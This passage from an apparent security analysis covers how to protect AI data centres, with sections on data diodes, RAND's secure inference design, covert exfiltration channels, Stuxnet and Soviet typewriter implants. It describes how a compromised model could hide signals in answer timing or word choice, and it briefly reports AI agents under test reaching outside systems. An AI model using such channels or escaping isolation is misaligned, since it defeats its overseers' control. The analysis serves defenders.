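Training a model on secrets weakens the usual controls over who may read what. When a static model answers a question, the system around it can fetch only the documents that the user may see. Training blends thousands of documents into one set of weights, where nobody can attach a permission to a single fact. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, that such a model might reveal an agent's name to someone in the military without the necessary clearance. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* describes a leak to the public as unlikely because the Pentagon's systems do not reach the internet, but an air gap does not prevent leaks between users inside the isolated network.

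The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users with the same permissions. Each model would then learn from less data, and the Pentagon would have to divide the accelerators among the models. The weights would also be classified, presumably at the level of the most sensitive document in the training data. Anyone who stole them could query the model for as long as they liked.

### Daily operation without a connection

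An ordinary server fetches things from the internet in the background, such as software packages, security updates, the exact time and lists of revoked certificates. Staff at an isolated facility have to run a local version of each service and update it by hand. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, writes that besides buying accelerators and loading a model, the organisation has to build monitoring, identity checks, audit records and the software that connects the model to people's work. He is a technologist at DXC, a contractor that sells this kind of engineering, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty.

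Bringing in a new model is fairly simple, because a terabyte of weights fits on one drive. Staff download the file on a connected machine, check the publisher's digital signature, scan the file and copy it to a new drive. Inside the facility, they check the signature again and try the model on a few servers before installing it on the rest. The signature proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the model is free of hidden behaviour. The drive can also carry an infection, as several attacks on air-gapped networks have shown.

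Patches follow the same route, but they arrive continually. Suppose a facility imports updates once a month and tests them for two weeks before use. A new fix then waits about 15 days on average for the next import and 14 more for testing, so the facility runs with each publicly known flaw for about a month. This is less dangerous than on a connected network, where anyone could try to exploit the flaw, but an insider would still have about a month to exploit it using published instructions.

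Attestation also becomes harder. To judge a device's signed statement, the operator needs the manufacturer's lists of genuine firmware versions and revoked keys. A connected server can look these up at every check, but an isolated facility relies on the last copies it imported, so it would still accept a key that the manufacturer has revoked since then because of a theft.

Commercial software often contacts the supplier to confirm that the customer has paid. Customers with isolated systems need a licence file or their own licence server, and must import renewals before the old licence expires. If they are late, the software may stop working, much as it would if a saboteur had hidden a timer in it.

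Manufacturers normally use logs and crash reports to find faults. But a crash report can contain whatever was in memory, including pieces of the weights or of a secret question, so an isolated facility can't simply send it to the manufacturer. Its staff have to remove the sensitive parts, reproduce the fault on an unclassified machine, or bring in a technician with a security clearance.

If one accelerator in twenty failed each year, a machine with 2,560 of them would lose 128, or about one every three days. Failed parts that may still hold data cannot go back to the manufacturer under warranty. Server makers therefore sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements. Agencies destroy the old drives, grinding solid-state ones into particles of about two millimetres. This closes off one way of stealing data, but it also stops the manufacturer from finding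 out why a part failed and may destroy evidence of tampering.

Isolated users also get new models late. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, about 14 months before Microsoft's isolated copy went live, and released its successor, GPT-4o, in the same month as that copy. According to Galpin-Swan, cloud companies also supply their models with ready-made search, tools and tuning, so an isolated customer with an open model has to do much more engineering to get comparable results.

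Some users accept these drawbacks because they can't send their data to a cloud service, so their alternative to a year-old model is no model at all. Robert Gilman, who sells to the American military for the software company Cloudera, says in ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments* that intelligence teams already run language-processing models directly on classified data inside air-gapped networks.

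### RAND's secure inference data centre

The government systems above are adaptations of ordinary clouds and supercomputers. In August 2026, RAND proposed a purpose-built SL5 facility that only runs finished models, which it calls a secure inference data centre (SIDC). It is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data, and to keep anyone from altering them. This aim is wider than that of RAND's 2024 report, which left out sabotage.

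RAND's design relies mainly on strict partitions inside the system, data diodes between them, and formal verification of the rules for passing data between partitions. Its engineers would work from "concept to circuit", first deciding what the facility has to do and then leaving out every feature it doesn't need for that purpose.

The March 2026 slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) show how such pruning works. Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, applied a safety-engineering method called STPA to an AI data centre facing a hostile state. They started from the losses the owner cannot accept rather than from a list of attacks. They then wrote down every step of the facility's work, removed as many steps as possible, and set constraints on whatever controlled the rest. They came to see the data centre as a factory, with material going in, a fixed process,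 and a product coming out. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". Governments have generally built their isolated systems that way so far, and the SL5 draft standard also takes the form of added controls.

### How a data diode works

The usual data diode is an optical fibre with a laser at one end and a light detector at the other. An ordinary fibre connection has both at each end. Because the diode's receiving end has no laser, an attacker who controls all the software on that side still cannot send anything back. Patton, an American maker of network equipment, sells diodes as small modules that fit standard network switch sockets and carry 10 gigabits per second (Patton, 2026).

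Most network software doesn't work over such a link because it relies on the receiver to confirm each batch of data. Designers work around this by putting a helper computer on each side. The sending-side helper confirms receipt to the original sender, strips the data down to a plain stream and transmits it. The receiving-side helper rebuilds an ordinary connection from the stream. Neither helper can tell the sender whether the data reached the other side.

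The sender therefore has to guard against losses in advance. A terabyte makes about 667 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If one packet in a million gets lost, 667 will be missing and the file will be useless. If the sender transmits everything twice and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a trillion:

expected missing packets = 667,000,000 × (1/1,000,000)² ≈ 0.0007

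About one transfer in 1,500 would then fail. Practical systems use error-correcting codes, which achieve similar reliability with less extra data.

A diode controls only the direction of data, so a terabyte of weights could leave through an outgoing 10 Gbit/s diode in a little over 13 minutes. An outgoing link from the weights must therefore also be slow, like the capped line out of a Weight Enclave in the SL5 draft. The cap can also be physical. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a cable's bandwidth limits how much data anyone can take out through it, even if the security protocols fail.

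A diode also does not stop harmful input, such as a virus, a poisoned training example or an instruction to misbehave, from crossing in the permitted direction. Some diodes check the form of the data. Owl Cyber Defense's *U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent™ as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode* (2026) describes one that takes incoming messages apart, checks them and rebuilds them entirely in hardware, at up to 100 Gbit/s. This removes malformed messages that might exploit a flaw in the receiving computer, but it does not remove correctly formed messages with malicious contents.

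Both product descriptions come from the sellers, though the sellers mention American government approval in both. A diode also comes from a supplier, and a hostile one could hide a second laser in it. The laser would be much easier to find than a change to an accelerator, since a technician can open a sample module or measure whether any light comes out of the receiving end.

### A query's way in and out

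The simplest way to use a model behind a diode is at the machine that runs it. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an air-gapped terminal that runs its model on the device and receives new data over a one-way broadcast. The terminal shows answers on its own screen, so it needs no outgoing link. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the idea. With this design, every user would need a machine powerful enough for the model, and every machine would hold a copy of the weights.

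A data centre with distant users needs two one-way links, one in each direction. The following route illustrates how a facility with RAND's partitions and diodes could work.

1. A user types a question at a terminal. The terminal puts it into a fixed format, with a number, a maximum length and a signature that proves who sent it.
2. An outer partition checks the user's allowance and sends the question through the incoming diode, with extra data to correct errors.
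3. An intake partition checks the format and the signature. It discards anything irregular and has no means of explaining why.
4. The question passes over a second one-way link to the partition with the weights, where the model writes an answer.
5. The answer goes over a third link to a release partition, which cuts it off at the maximum length, pads it to a standard size and holds it until the next scheduled time.
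6. A slow outgoing diode carries it to the outer partition, which uses the number to match it with the question. If no answer comes, the user asks again.

Together, the links form a loop, so an attacker who can send questions and read answers has two-way communication with the model. Like the enclaves in the SL5 draft, the system is not strictly air-gapped. However, the design forces all traffic through a few simple checkpoints in a known order. Nobody outside can open a connection to the machine with the weights, look for other services on it, or use the incoming link to get data out.

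Padding and schedules are meant to stop a compromised model or server from sending signals through permitted answers. If it could choose among 16 delays before replying, each answer would carry four hidden bits. A fixed schedule removes that channel but reduces capacity. At 10 kbit/s and roughly 32 bits per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 3.2 seconds to send, so the line could carry 27,000 a day. If the release partition padded every answer to 4,000 tokens, the line could carry only 6,750.

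*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway for the same purpose, but for inspectors checking whether a country keeps to an AI agreement. Taps on every cable connecting the cluster to the outside world compute a digital fingerprint of all data, so that an auditor can later demand the original. The gateway erases hidden signals that the fingerprints cannot deal with, such as those in the timing, the analogue form of the signal, or unused parts of network messages.

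Signals in the wording of an answer are harder to remove. If a tampered system can choose between two equally good words once in every ten tokens, a 500-token answer can hide 50 bits, and six answers are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take 160 billion answers, or about 440 years at a million answers a day.

Even ordinary answers leak information about a model, because a customer who collects enough of them can train an imitation. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) addresses this problem on small devices by limiting how often anyone may run the model. The model's provider sets the limit because it knows the model best. The outer partition could enforce a limit for each user, but a group of users could still pool their answers. That risk is manageable in a facility open only to a few vetted agencies, but it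 would be much harder to manage in a public service.

### Formal verification and the hardware under it

A formal proof can show that a program or circuit meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, for every possible input. Testing can't show this, because a 1,000-byte question can take 2^8000 forms and a tester could try only a tiny fraction of them. For the intake partition, a proof might establish that the program either turns each input into a correctly formed question or discards it, and that no input can make the program write outside its own memory.

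RAND wants this kind of proof for the protocols between partitions, and formal methods more generally for components that need high assurance. In the route above, the likely candidates are the format checker, the release gate and the code that handles keys. The proofs would cover components around the AI model but not the model itself, because nobody knows how to write a precise specification of a harmless or truthful answer.

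Small programs are much easier to verify than large ones, which is another reason to prune features. Galois' *HighVoltage* describes a trial that RAND's AI security centre conceived and funded. Galois and another firm, Math, Inc., will use AI to try to prove that about 1,200 lines of the Linux version of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections, follow its protocol and handle memory safely. Linux as a whole has tens of millions of lines, so a facility that ran its checkpoints on an ordinary operating system would leave nearly all of their code unproved.

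The best-known practical success comes from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which had researchers write mathematically verified flight software for a quadcopter. According to an opinion piece in Defense One (2025), expert teams then tried to break into it and failed. A proof rules out only the failures that its specification describes, so the piece goes too far in calling the software unbreakable.

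A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. The processor must carry out each instruction correctly, memory must keep its contents, and no other device may write into that memory. Rowhammer breaks the second assumption, and a malicious network card or BMC could break the third. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals data from ordinary processors by measuring small differences in timing. The chips gave correct results, but proofs that considered only the results did not cover timing.

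RAND's method is meant to extend the proof down to the circuit, which would remove some of these assumptions. The proof would still depend on the last one, that the factory built the circuit as designed. If someone there added a hardware Trojan, the proof would still be valid for the design but would not apply to the chip in the rack.

This is less of a problem for the checkpoints than for the accelerators. A format checker or a slow release gate needs little computing power, so an owner could have the chip for it made on older equipment in a trusted factory, keep the design small and examine samples closely. The accelerators must come from the few companies that can make them. RAND says an SIDC can be built today with proven technologies, which in practice must mean commercial accelerators. If an accelerator had been tampered with, the checkpoints would protect its owner much better against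 theft than against sabotage, as with the SL5 draft.

A more ambitious version would put the weights and the computation into one sealed device, which Gekker and colleagues call a secure weight module. It would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a small set of commands through an interface enforced in hardware. The owner would then have to trust the module's maker and would have even less opportunity to look inside.

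### What fixed software and restricted access buy

Comer and Young list five design choices for their data centre without analysing their advantages and drawbacks, but most of these are easy to infer.

| Question | Their choice | What an attacker loses | What the owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent service | Chances to exploit hurried repairs and skipped checks | Users may have to wait |
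| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Malicious updates and remote control | Old flaws and old models stay |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Unneeded functions with flaws in them | More engineering, fewer suppliers |
| Flow of material | Restricted physical inputs | Altered drives and spare parts | Spares bought years ahead |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Insiders and visiting technicians | Broken machines stay broken |

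The fourth and fifth choices could close the repair route almost completely. At the same failure rate of one accelerator in twenty each year, about 86% would still work after three years (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An owner who sealed the building for that time would therefore have to install about 17% more accelerators than the work requires. No parts would enter or leave for repair, and no technician would touch the racks. However, the spares would share any Trojan in the original delivery.

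Fixed software also helps the operator detect sabotage. If the model and its software never change, the operator can run the same test questions every day and compare the answers with a stored set. With suitable settings the answers should match exactly, so any difference points to a fault or tampering. The government's systems lack this stable reference because they receive regular patches and new models. A back door that waits for a rare trigger would pass the daily test, but the operator could run important questions on two makes of accelerator and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences.

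Training can't work under these conditions, because developers change their code daily, bring in huge amounts of data and need many people close to the machines. Running a finished model only requires passing short texts in and out of a program that doesn't change. Even for running models, many customers would find an SIDC useless, because it could not search the web, operate other software for the user or receive a better model next month. RAND accepts that these restrictions rule out general use, and it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

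Emergency response is a slightly odd choice for a facility of this kind if the facility follows Comer and Young in accepting delays and interruptions, because people dealing with a disaster may need answers at once. However, a dedicated facility could keep running when the internet fails, provided that its links to users do not depend on the internet.

An SIDC is better suited to national security work, and best suited to a model trained on classified data. A commercial model in an SIDC usually has less-protected copies elsewhere, while a model trained on military secrets would exist only on the government's side. It would still have to be trained at a less strict facility, however, and anyone who copied it there would not need to attack the SIDC.

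## Malware and signals that have crossed air gaps

Attackers have crossed air gaps repeatedly, and in nearly every publicly known case a person carried the malware across on a removable drive or a laptop. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel.

### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

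The plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of fast, fragile centrifuges. The Siemens industrial controllers that run the motors and valves had no internet connection. But engineers program such controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, which gave the attackers a way in.

An early version of Stuxnet was in use by 2007. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, it spread only through project files for Siemens's engineering software. People shared these files on removable drives or by email. A version from 2009 could also copy itself across local networks, and through USB drives to computers without the Siemens software. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) suggests that the attackers had lost their direct route to the computers of authorised staff and needed the program to reach them by spreading on its own.

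Each copy of Stuxnet's later versions kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* uses the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* identifies four of them as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, all suppliers of industrial automation, and the fifth as most likely Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. Langner argues that the attackers chose contractors because they had much weaker security than the plant and would eventually carry their laptops and USB sticks past the guards and connect them to the most critical systems.

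The logs don't show how the malware reached the first computer or how it entered the plant. Kaspersky almost rules out a USB drive for the first step, because that computer was infected only about 12 hours after the attackers finished building the file. Accounts of the second step disagree about who the mole was, though both describe someone with an ordinary reason to be in the building. Zetter and Modderkolk's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019) relies on intelligence sources and describes an Iranian engineer, recruited by the Dutch intelligence service, who entered Natanz as a mechanic for a front company. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* relays a later investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which identified the mole as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged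 Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* puts his part in 2008 rather than 2007.

### Sabotage without a connection

The early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of the system that protects the centrifuges from damage. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The later version attacked the motors. According to Langner, it raised the rotors' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed. This took 50 minutes and made the rotors pass through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

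Stuxnet did not need outside instructions to carry out its sabotage. Symantec found that the program contained all its sabotage code, because its target computers were unlikely to have internet access. Copies on the same local network could update one another. Stuxnet kept working after Iran blocked traffic to the attackers' servers in August 2010. Langner adds that the attackers could not have called off the attack, since the program had no function for removing its code from an infected controller.

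The attackers needed years of preparation to achieve this independence. Langner believes they must have tested the program on a working copy of the centrifuge system, filled with real uranium gas. Still, a change in the number of centrifuges in each group would have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did make such changes. A saboteur of AI training would face a worse version of this problem, because developers change their software much more often than engineers rebuild an enrichment plant.

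The extent of the damage Stuxnet caused is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. Up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years. He thinks the attackers chose to wear out the rotors rather than cause a catastrophic failure, so that the engineers would doubt their own competence. The plant's poor reliability helped to hide the attack, and daily accelerator failures in an AI data centre would help to hide one in the same way.

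### Discovery

Someone uploaded the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, in 2007, but no antivirus company recognised what it was. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian company, reported the later version in June 2010. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) credits Sergey Ulasen, who then worked at VirusBlokAda, with finding it.

The features that helped the later version spread also led to its discovery. It exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and its drivers carried valid digital signatures made with stolen certificates. Contractors took it to their other clients, and by the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Langner doubts that anyone would have found the early version without the later one. If an attacker targeted a single facility with malware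 that did not copy itself, outside researchers might never get a sample, so the facility's own staff would have to find the malware.

### Seventeen frameworks and the USB drive

Stuxnet had an unusual purpose but crossed the air gap in a common way. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework here is a set of malicious programs that work together and covertly pass data between an isolated computer and the attacker. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and spied in some way. Stuxnet, for example, collected information about Siemens engineering projects. More than three quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows's autorun feature, which can start a program when someone plugs in or opens a drive.

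Most frameworks infect an ordinary connected computer first and wait for someone to plug in a drive that will later be used on the isolated side. About half only send data out, so the attacker has to decide in advance which files to look for and cannot change the instructions later. A few need no connected computer, but someone on site has to prepare the drive and collect it afterwards.

The American military found the worm Agent.btz on its networks in 2008. According to Guri (2018), someone left an infected drive in the car park of an American base in the Middle East, and someone else plugged it into a laptop on a military network. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing the worm. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists a classified network among those infected.

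The method still worked more than a decade later. In 2024, ESET described a spying group called GoldenJackal, which attacked isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019. The group used a second set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET could not say which state, if any, was behind the group, or how it first got in.

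In the embassy attack, an infected office computer hid malware on a USB drive, and a staff member unknowingly carried the malware to an isolated computer. There, it wrote a description of that computer onto the drive. When the drive returned to the office, the infected computer sent the description to the attackers. They sent back programs for the isolated computer, which staff carried over on the drive's next trip. Each exchange between the attackers and the isolated computer therefore took as long as staff needed to carry the drive there and back.

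Getting a reply by removable drive is slow, but one trip is enough to remove a complete set of model weights. The removable drive is the only route in this section that is known to have been used in practice and can carry enough data for such a theft.

ESET found no confirmed case of real attackers using radio, sound or another covert physical signal to cross an air gap. The finding is useful for setting priorities, but it is weak evidence that nobody does it. Security companies learn of new malware mainly from reports that their products send back, and isolated computers send none. SecurityWeek notes that one framework, USBStealer, dates from 2005 but was not publicly described until 2014. ESET knew of three of the 17 frameworks only from leaked documents and had no samples of them. A spy service that could receive signals from outside a building would probably also leave less evidence than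 one that relied on infected drives.

The focus on Windows is only partly reassuring for an AI facility. Its servers usually run Linux, but staff workstations may run Windows, and the systems that control cooling and power often do too.

These cases differ from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems, because the isolation that failed in those tests was logical, not physical.

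### Signals from isolated hardware

Researchers have studied covert signals far more than attackers are known to have used them. Much of the work comes from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Guri groups the channels into acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal. He says his experiments assume that the attacker already has malware running on the isolated network. A covert channel is therefore a way to get data out after another attack has succeeded. An implant or a tampered accelerator could serve the same purpose as the malware.

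These methods generally work by having a program switch the hardware between two states that a nearby sensor can tell apart, so that the pattern encodes ones and zeros. Changing currents in a cable give off radio waves. A fan's sound changes with its speed, so a computer without a loudspeaker can still send data as sound. An indicator light can flicker too fast for people to see, but a light sensor can detect it. A heavy workload draws more current from the mains and warms the air, and a temperature sensor in the next computer can detect the heat.

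The table gives the highest rates that Guri's group reported for six experiments, and how long each would take to send an encryption key or a terabyte of weights. The times don't include error correction, which would make them longer.

| Signal | Receiver | Highest rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (2015) | Another computer, up to 40 cm away | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 110 million years |
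| Fan noise (2016) | Phone, up to 8 m away | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Mains current (2018) | Probe at the building's electrical panel | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Radio from a display cable (2014) | Phone, up to 7 m away | 480 bits a second | 0.5 seconds | 530 years |
| Mains current (2018) | Probe on the computer's own power line | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
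| Disk activity light (2017) | Light sensor in direct view | 4,000 bits a second | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |

The highest rate may not be achievable at the longest distance, since a weaker signal usually has to be sent more slowly. The experiments used ordinary computers, mostly in offices or laboratories. In a data hall, a receiver would have to pick out one machine from thousands of others with their own fans, lights and changing loads.

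Some equipment leaks data through its emissions even without malware. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Such leaks expose whatever the equipment is processing, whereas malware can search for the most valuable secret and transmit it repeatedly until the receiver has a clean copy.

### Which assets the signals threaten

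At 10 bits per second, the difference between a key and a model is enormous:

256 bits / 10 bits per second = 25.6 seconds

8 × 10^12 bits / 10 bits per second = 8 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 25,000 years

If an attacker compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, sending them would still take more than 6,000 years. To steal a terabyte within one year, an attacker would need to send a steady 250,000 bits per second, about 60 times the fastest rate in the table.

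An attacker might try to get round this by using many machines at once. If 10,000 servers each sent a different part of the weights at 10 bits per second, the theft would take two and a half years. But the attacker would need malware on every server and receivers that could separate 10,000 similar signals. On shared power lines the signals would interfere with each other, and with short-range channels the receivers would have to be inside the data hall.

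Secrets between these two sizes are in more danger than the weights. At 10 bits per second, a channel could leak about 39 megabytes in a year, or some 20,000 pages of plain text at 2,000 characters a page. That could include passwords, the design of a model, the main training code and the results of important experiments. If a government agency isolates AI to protect its users' questions and documents, a slow channel could expose them. The threat is smaller for a developer who mainly fears the theft of weights.

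Keys are the exception, because a thief may already have copied one of the encrypted drives that carry data between enclaves. Changing the key afterwards would not help, since the old key would still open the copy. The owner can reduce the risk by using a different key for each drive and keeping keys in separate hardware that never releases them to the server.

### What countermeasures achieve

ESET advises defenders to deal with the methods that real attackers have used before turning to theoretical ones. For an AI facility, that means starting with drives and laptops. Staff can block unused ports, allow only numbered drives that the facility owns, and keep each drive on one side of the gap, because GoldenJackal's embassy attack depended on drives that went back and forth. Contractors can use laptops that the facility owns and keeps on site, which would have closed the route that Langner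 describes.

A one-way import station keeps incoming drives off the isolated network. Staff plug each drive into a separate computer, which scans the files and sends them through a data diode. Malware inside the network then can't use the drive to send stolen files out. Results still have to leave by another route, which needs its own controls.

An import station is less effective against sabotage. Stuxnet could travel inside a project file that an engineer had a good reason to bring in, and a scanner in 2007 would not have flagged the file. Signature checks have limits too. Symantec's timeline shows that the certificate authority Verisign revoked one of the stolen certificates on 16 July 2010, almost six months after the attackers had signed a driver with it. An isolated computer with an older list of revoked certificates would have kept accepting the driver. Software patches would have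 solved only part of the problem, because Stuxnet took over the controllers through normal features of the Siemens products. Langner therefore considers air gaps, antivirus software and patches inadequate against such attacks. These measures still remove easier routes, and ESET warns that attackers can exploit outdated systems even behind an air gap.

Shielding works well against radio signals. In open space the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the 100 dB of shielding that the SL5 draft requires around a rack weakens a signal as much as moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. Moving a fence from 10 metres to 100 metres from the building gains only 20 dB. But Guri's group has shown that low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through a metal enclosure that blocks radio, and the draft's requirement covers only frequencies above 1 kHz. Sound, heat and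 mains current need separate measures, such as insulation, space between machines and filters on the power supply.

Keeping receivers out may be simpler than suppressing every signal. Phones served as the receiver in several of Guri's experiments, and the SL5 draft already bans wireless devices and cameras from the protected area. Connected computers should also stand well away from isolated ones, because they could contain a usable microphone or temperature sensor. These rules do not address receivers hidden in the equipment by a supplier.

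Monitoring is the main defence against malware that is already inside, but the readings must come from somewhere the malware does not control. The operators at Natanz saw normal pressure on their screens because the data came through the infected controllers. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could probably have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protectors. A data centre could use power meters and temperature sensors that report over their own wiring instead of through each server's BMC, and staff could compare those readings with the work that the servers report. This would reveal a large change in activity, such as accelerators running when they should be idle, but would probably miss a back door that alters one calculation in a few billion.

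## Implants in equipment: the Moscow typewriters and the Supermicro allegation

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used implants inside IBM electric typewriters to read American diplomatic papers as secretaries typed them. This is one of the few cases in which the victims found the implants, took them apart and later published what they learned. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) recounts the case for the NSA's own history centre. It relies heavily on the agency's staff and archives, and it portrays the NSA more favourably than the State Department.

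### Emptying the Moscow embassy

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly country had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The device was wireless and worked by remote control, and someone without technical training could install it quickly. NSA analysts who examined it reasoned that only a large, modern industry could have made its parts, so the Soviets had probably made more than one. They also reasoned that if the Soviets went to such lengths against an American ally, they would surely do the same to the United States.

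The NSA decided to replace all the electronic equipment in the Moscow embassy, including teleprinters, computers, copiers and encryption devices, and examine the old machines at its headquarters in Maryland. Inspectors could work more thoroughly there, without Soviet interference. According to Maneki, the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring technicians who looked for bugs in embassies. President Reagan approved the plan, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984. Walter Deeley, who ran the NSA's communications security, gave his staff 100 days to exchange the equipment.

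The embassy had no central list of its equipment, and the original diagrams often didn't match the machines that suppliers had delivered. NSA staff therefore X-rayed and dismantled every replacement before shipping it and recorded anything unusual, so they could later check each machine against its record. They also coated components with a material that would reveal tampering, sealed the equipment in plastic bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could reproduce, and used staples with microscopic markings on the crates.

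About ten tons of equipment arrived in the spring of 1984. The embassy normally took large deliveries in spring because its outdoor hoist froze in winter. The ambassador told his staff that the equipment was an upgrade. The Soviets turned off the power to the lift after the first day, supposedly for maintenance, and the team had to carry most of the equipment by hand.

The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectric typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50 that suited the local power supply, so it replaced only the ones in the most sensitive offices.

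### The X-ray search

About 25 people searched the old equipment, first by eye and then by comparing X-rays with those of machines known to be clean. They began with the encryption devices, where many of them expected to find a bug, and turned to the typewriters later. On 23 July 1984 a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw many circuits around the keyboard.

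The next morning his colleagues argued about whether this was a bug, because some typewriters had a memory that could explain extra circuits. They became convinced it was a bug because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine and looked solid from outside.

Six of the 44 typewriters sent back from Moscow contained implants. Inspectors trained by the NSA then found seven more at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. Over half of the Moscow implants were in machines the NSA had left in place, and removing equipment only from the most sensitive offices would have missed them.

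The technician credited luck for his discovery and said he could easily have missed the coil after so many X-rays. The search had used 10,000 sheets of a Polaroid film, but the company made only about 3,000 sheets of it a year. One analyst had been discouraging his colleagues from taking so many pictures.

### How the implants read the typing

A Selectric prints with a ball that carries its characters. When a typist presses a key, a set of metal latches moves in a combination specific to that character and turns the ball to the right position. The Soviets replaced six of these latches with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the hollow bar detected the magnets' movements and turned them into digital signals.

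The implant compressed each keystroke into four bits and stored up to eight keystrokes before sending them by radio in one short burst. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so the listeners had to work out some characters from context. The implant could not detect spaces or hyphens because the typing ball did not move for them.

At five characters a second, a typist would have produced just 20 bits a second:

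5 characters per second × 4 bits = 20 bits per second

8 × 4 bits = 32 bits, or one burst every 1.6 seconds

This is about as slow as some of the covert channels Guri's group has tested. It is far too slow for stealing model weights, but it was fast enough for typed documents.

The Soviets kept improving the design, and the NSA identified five versions. The earliest ran on batteries and reached Moscow in 1976. Later ones took power from the typewriter, and the last arrived in January 1984, a month before Reagan approved the search. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. The FBI thought Soviet intelligence had most likely installed them while customs officials were holding the typewriters, and found no sign that an American had helped.

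### Why earlier inspections failed

When American inspectors examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978, the technician assumed that a bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor that helped the motor start. The implants of that time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged, so the X-rays missed them. In 1984 a change to the power switch revealed the implant, so the technician's assumption would have worked against a later version. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney in 1978 but never worked out its purpose.

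Radio searches failed because much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect such short bursts. Newer equipment might have detected them, but only if it was tuned to the right frequencies while the typewriter and implant were on. The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely when inspectors were nearby.

The design suggests that the Soviets knew how the Americans searched. They placed the signals in the same frequency band as their television stations. They also filtered out the harmonics (weaker signals at multiples of the main frequency), which one type of American detector relied on. An AI company should therefore expect a capable attacker to test an implant against any inspection method the company describes publicly.

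The FBI could not establish what the Soviets had learned, because it did not know which offices had used the 16 typewriters. The State Department routinely destroyed its inventory records every two years. An AI facility would face the same problem if it did not keep a lasting record of where each board had been and what it had processed.

GUNMAN succeeded because the NSA removed equipment before examining it, compared it with clean machines, and assumed that the opponent was skilled. Removing equipment for examination is hard at the scale of AI. The NSA took 11 tons of it from the embassy, about the weight of seven or eight Nvidia NVL72 racks, and a large data centre has thousands of racks. Owners would do better to inspect equipment before installing it, when they can remove a suspect machine without interrupting work.

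### Interception of shipments by Western agencies

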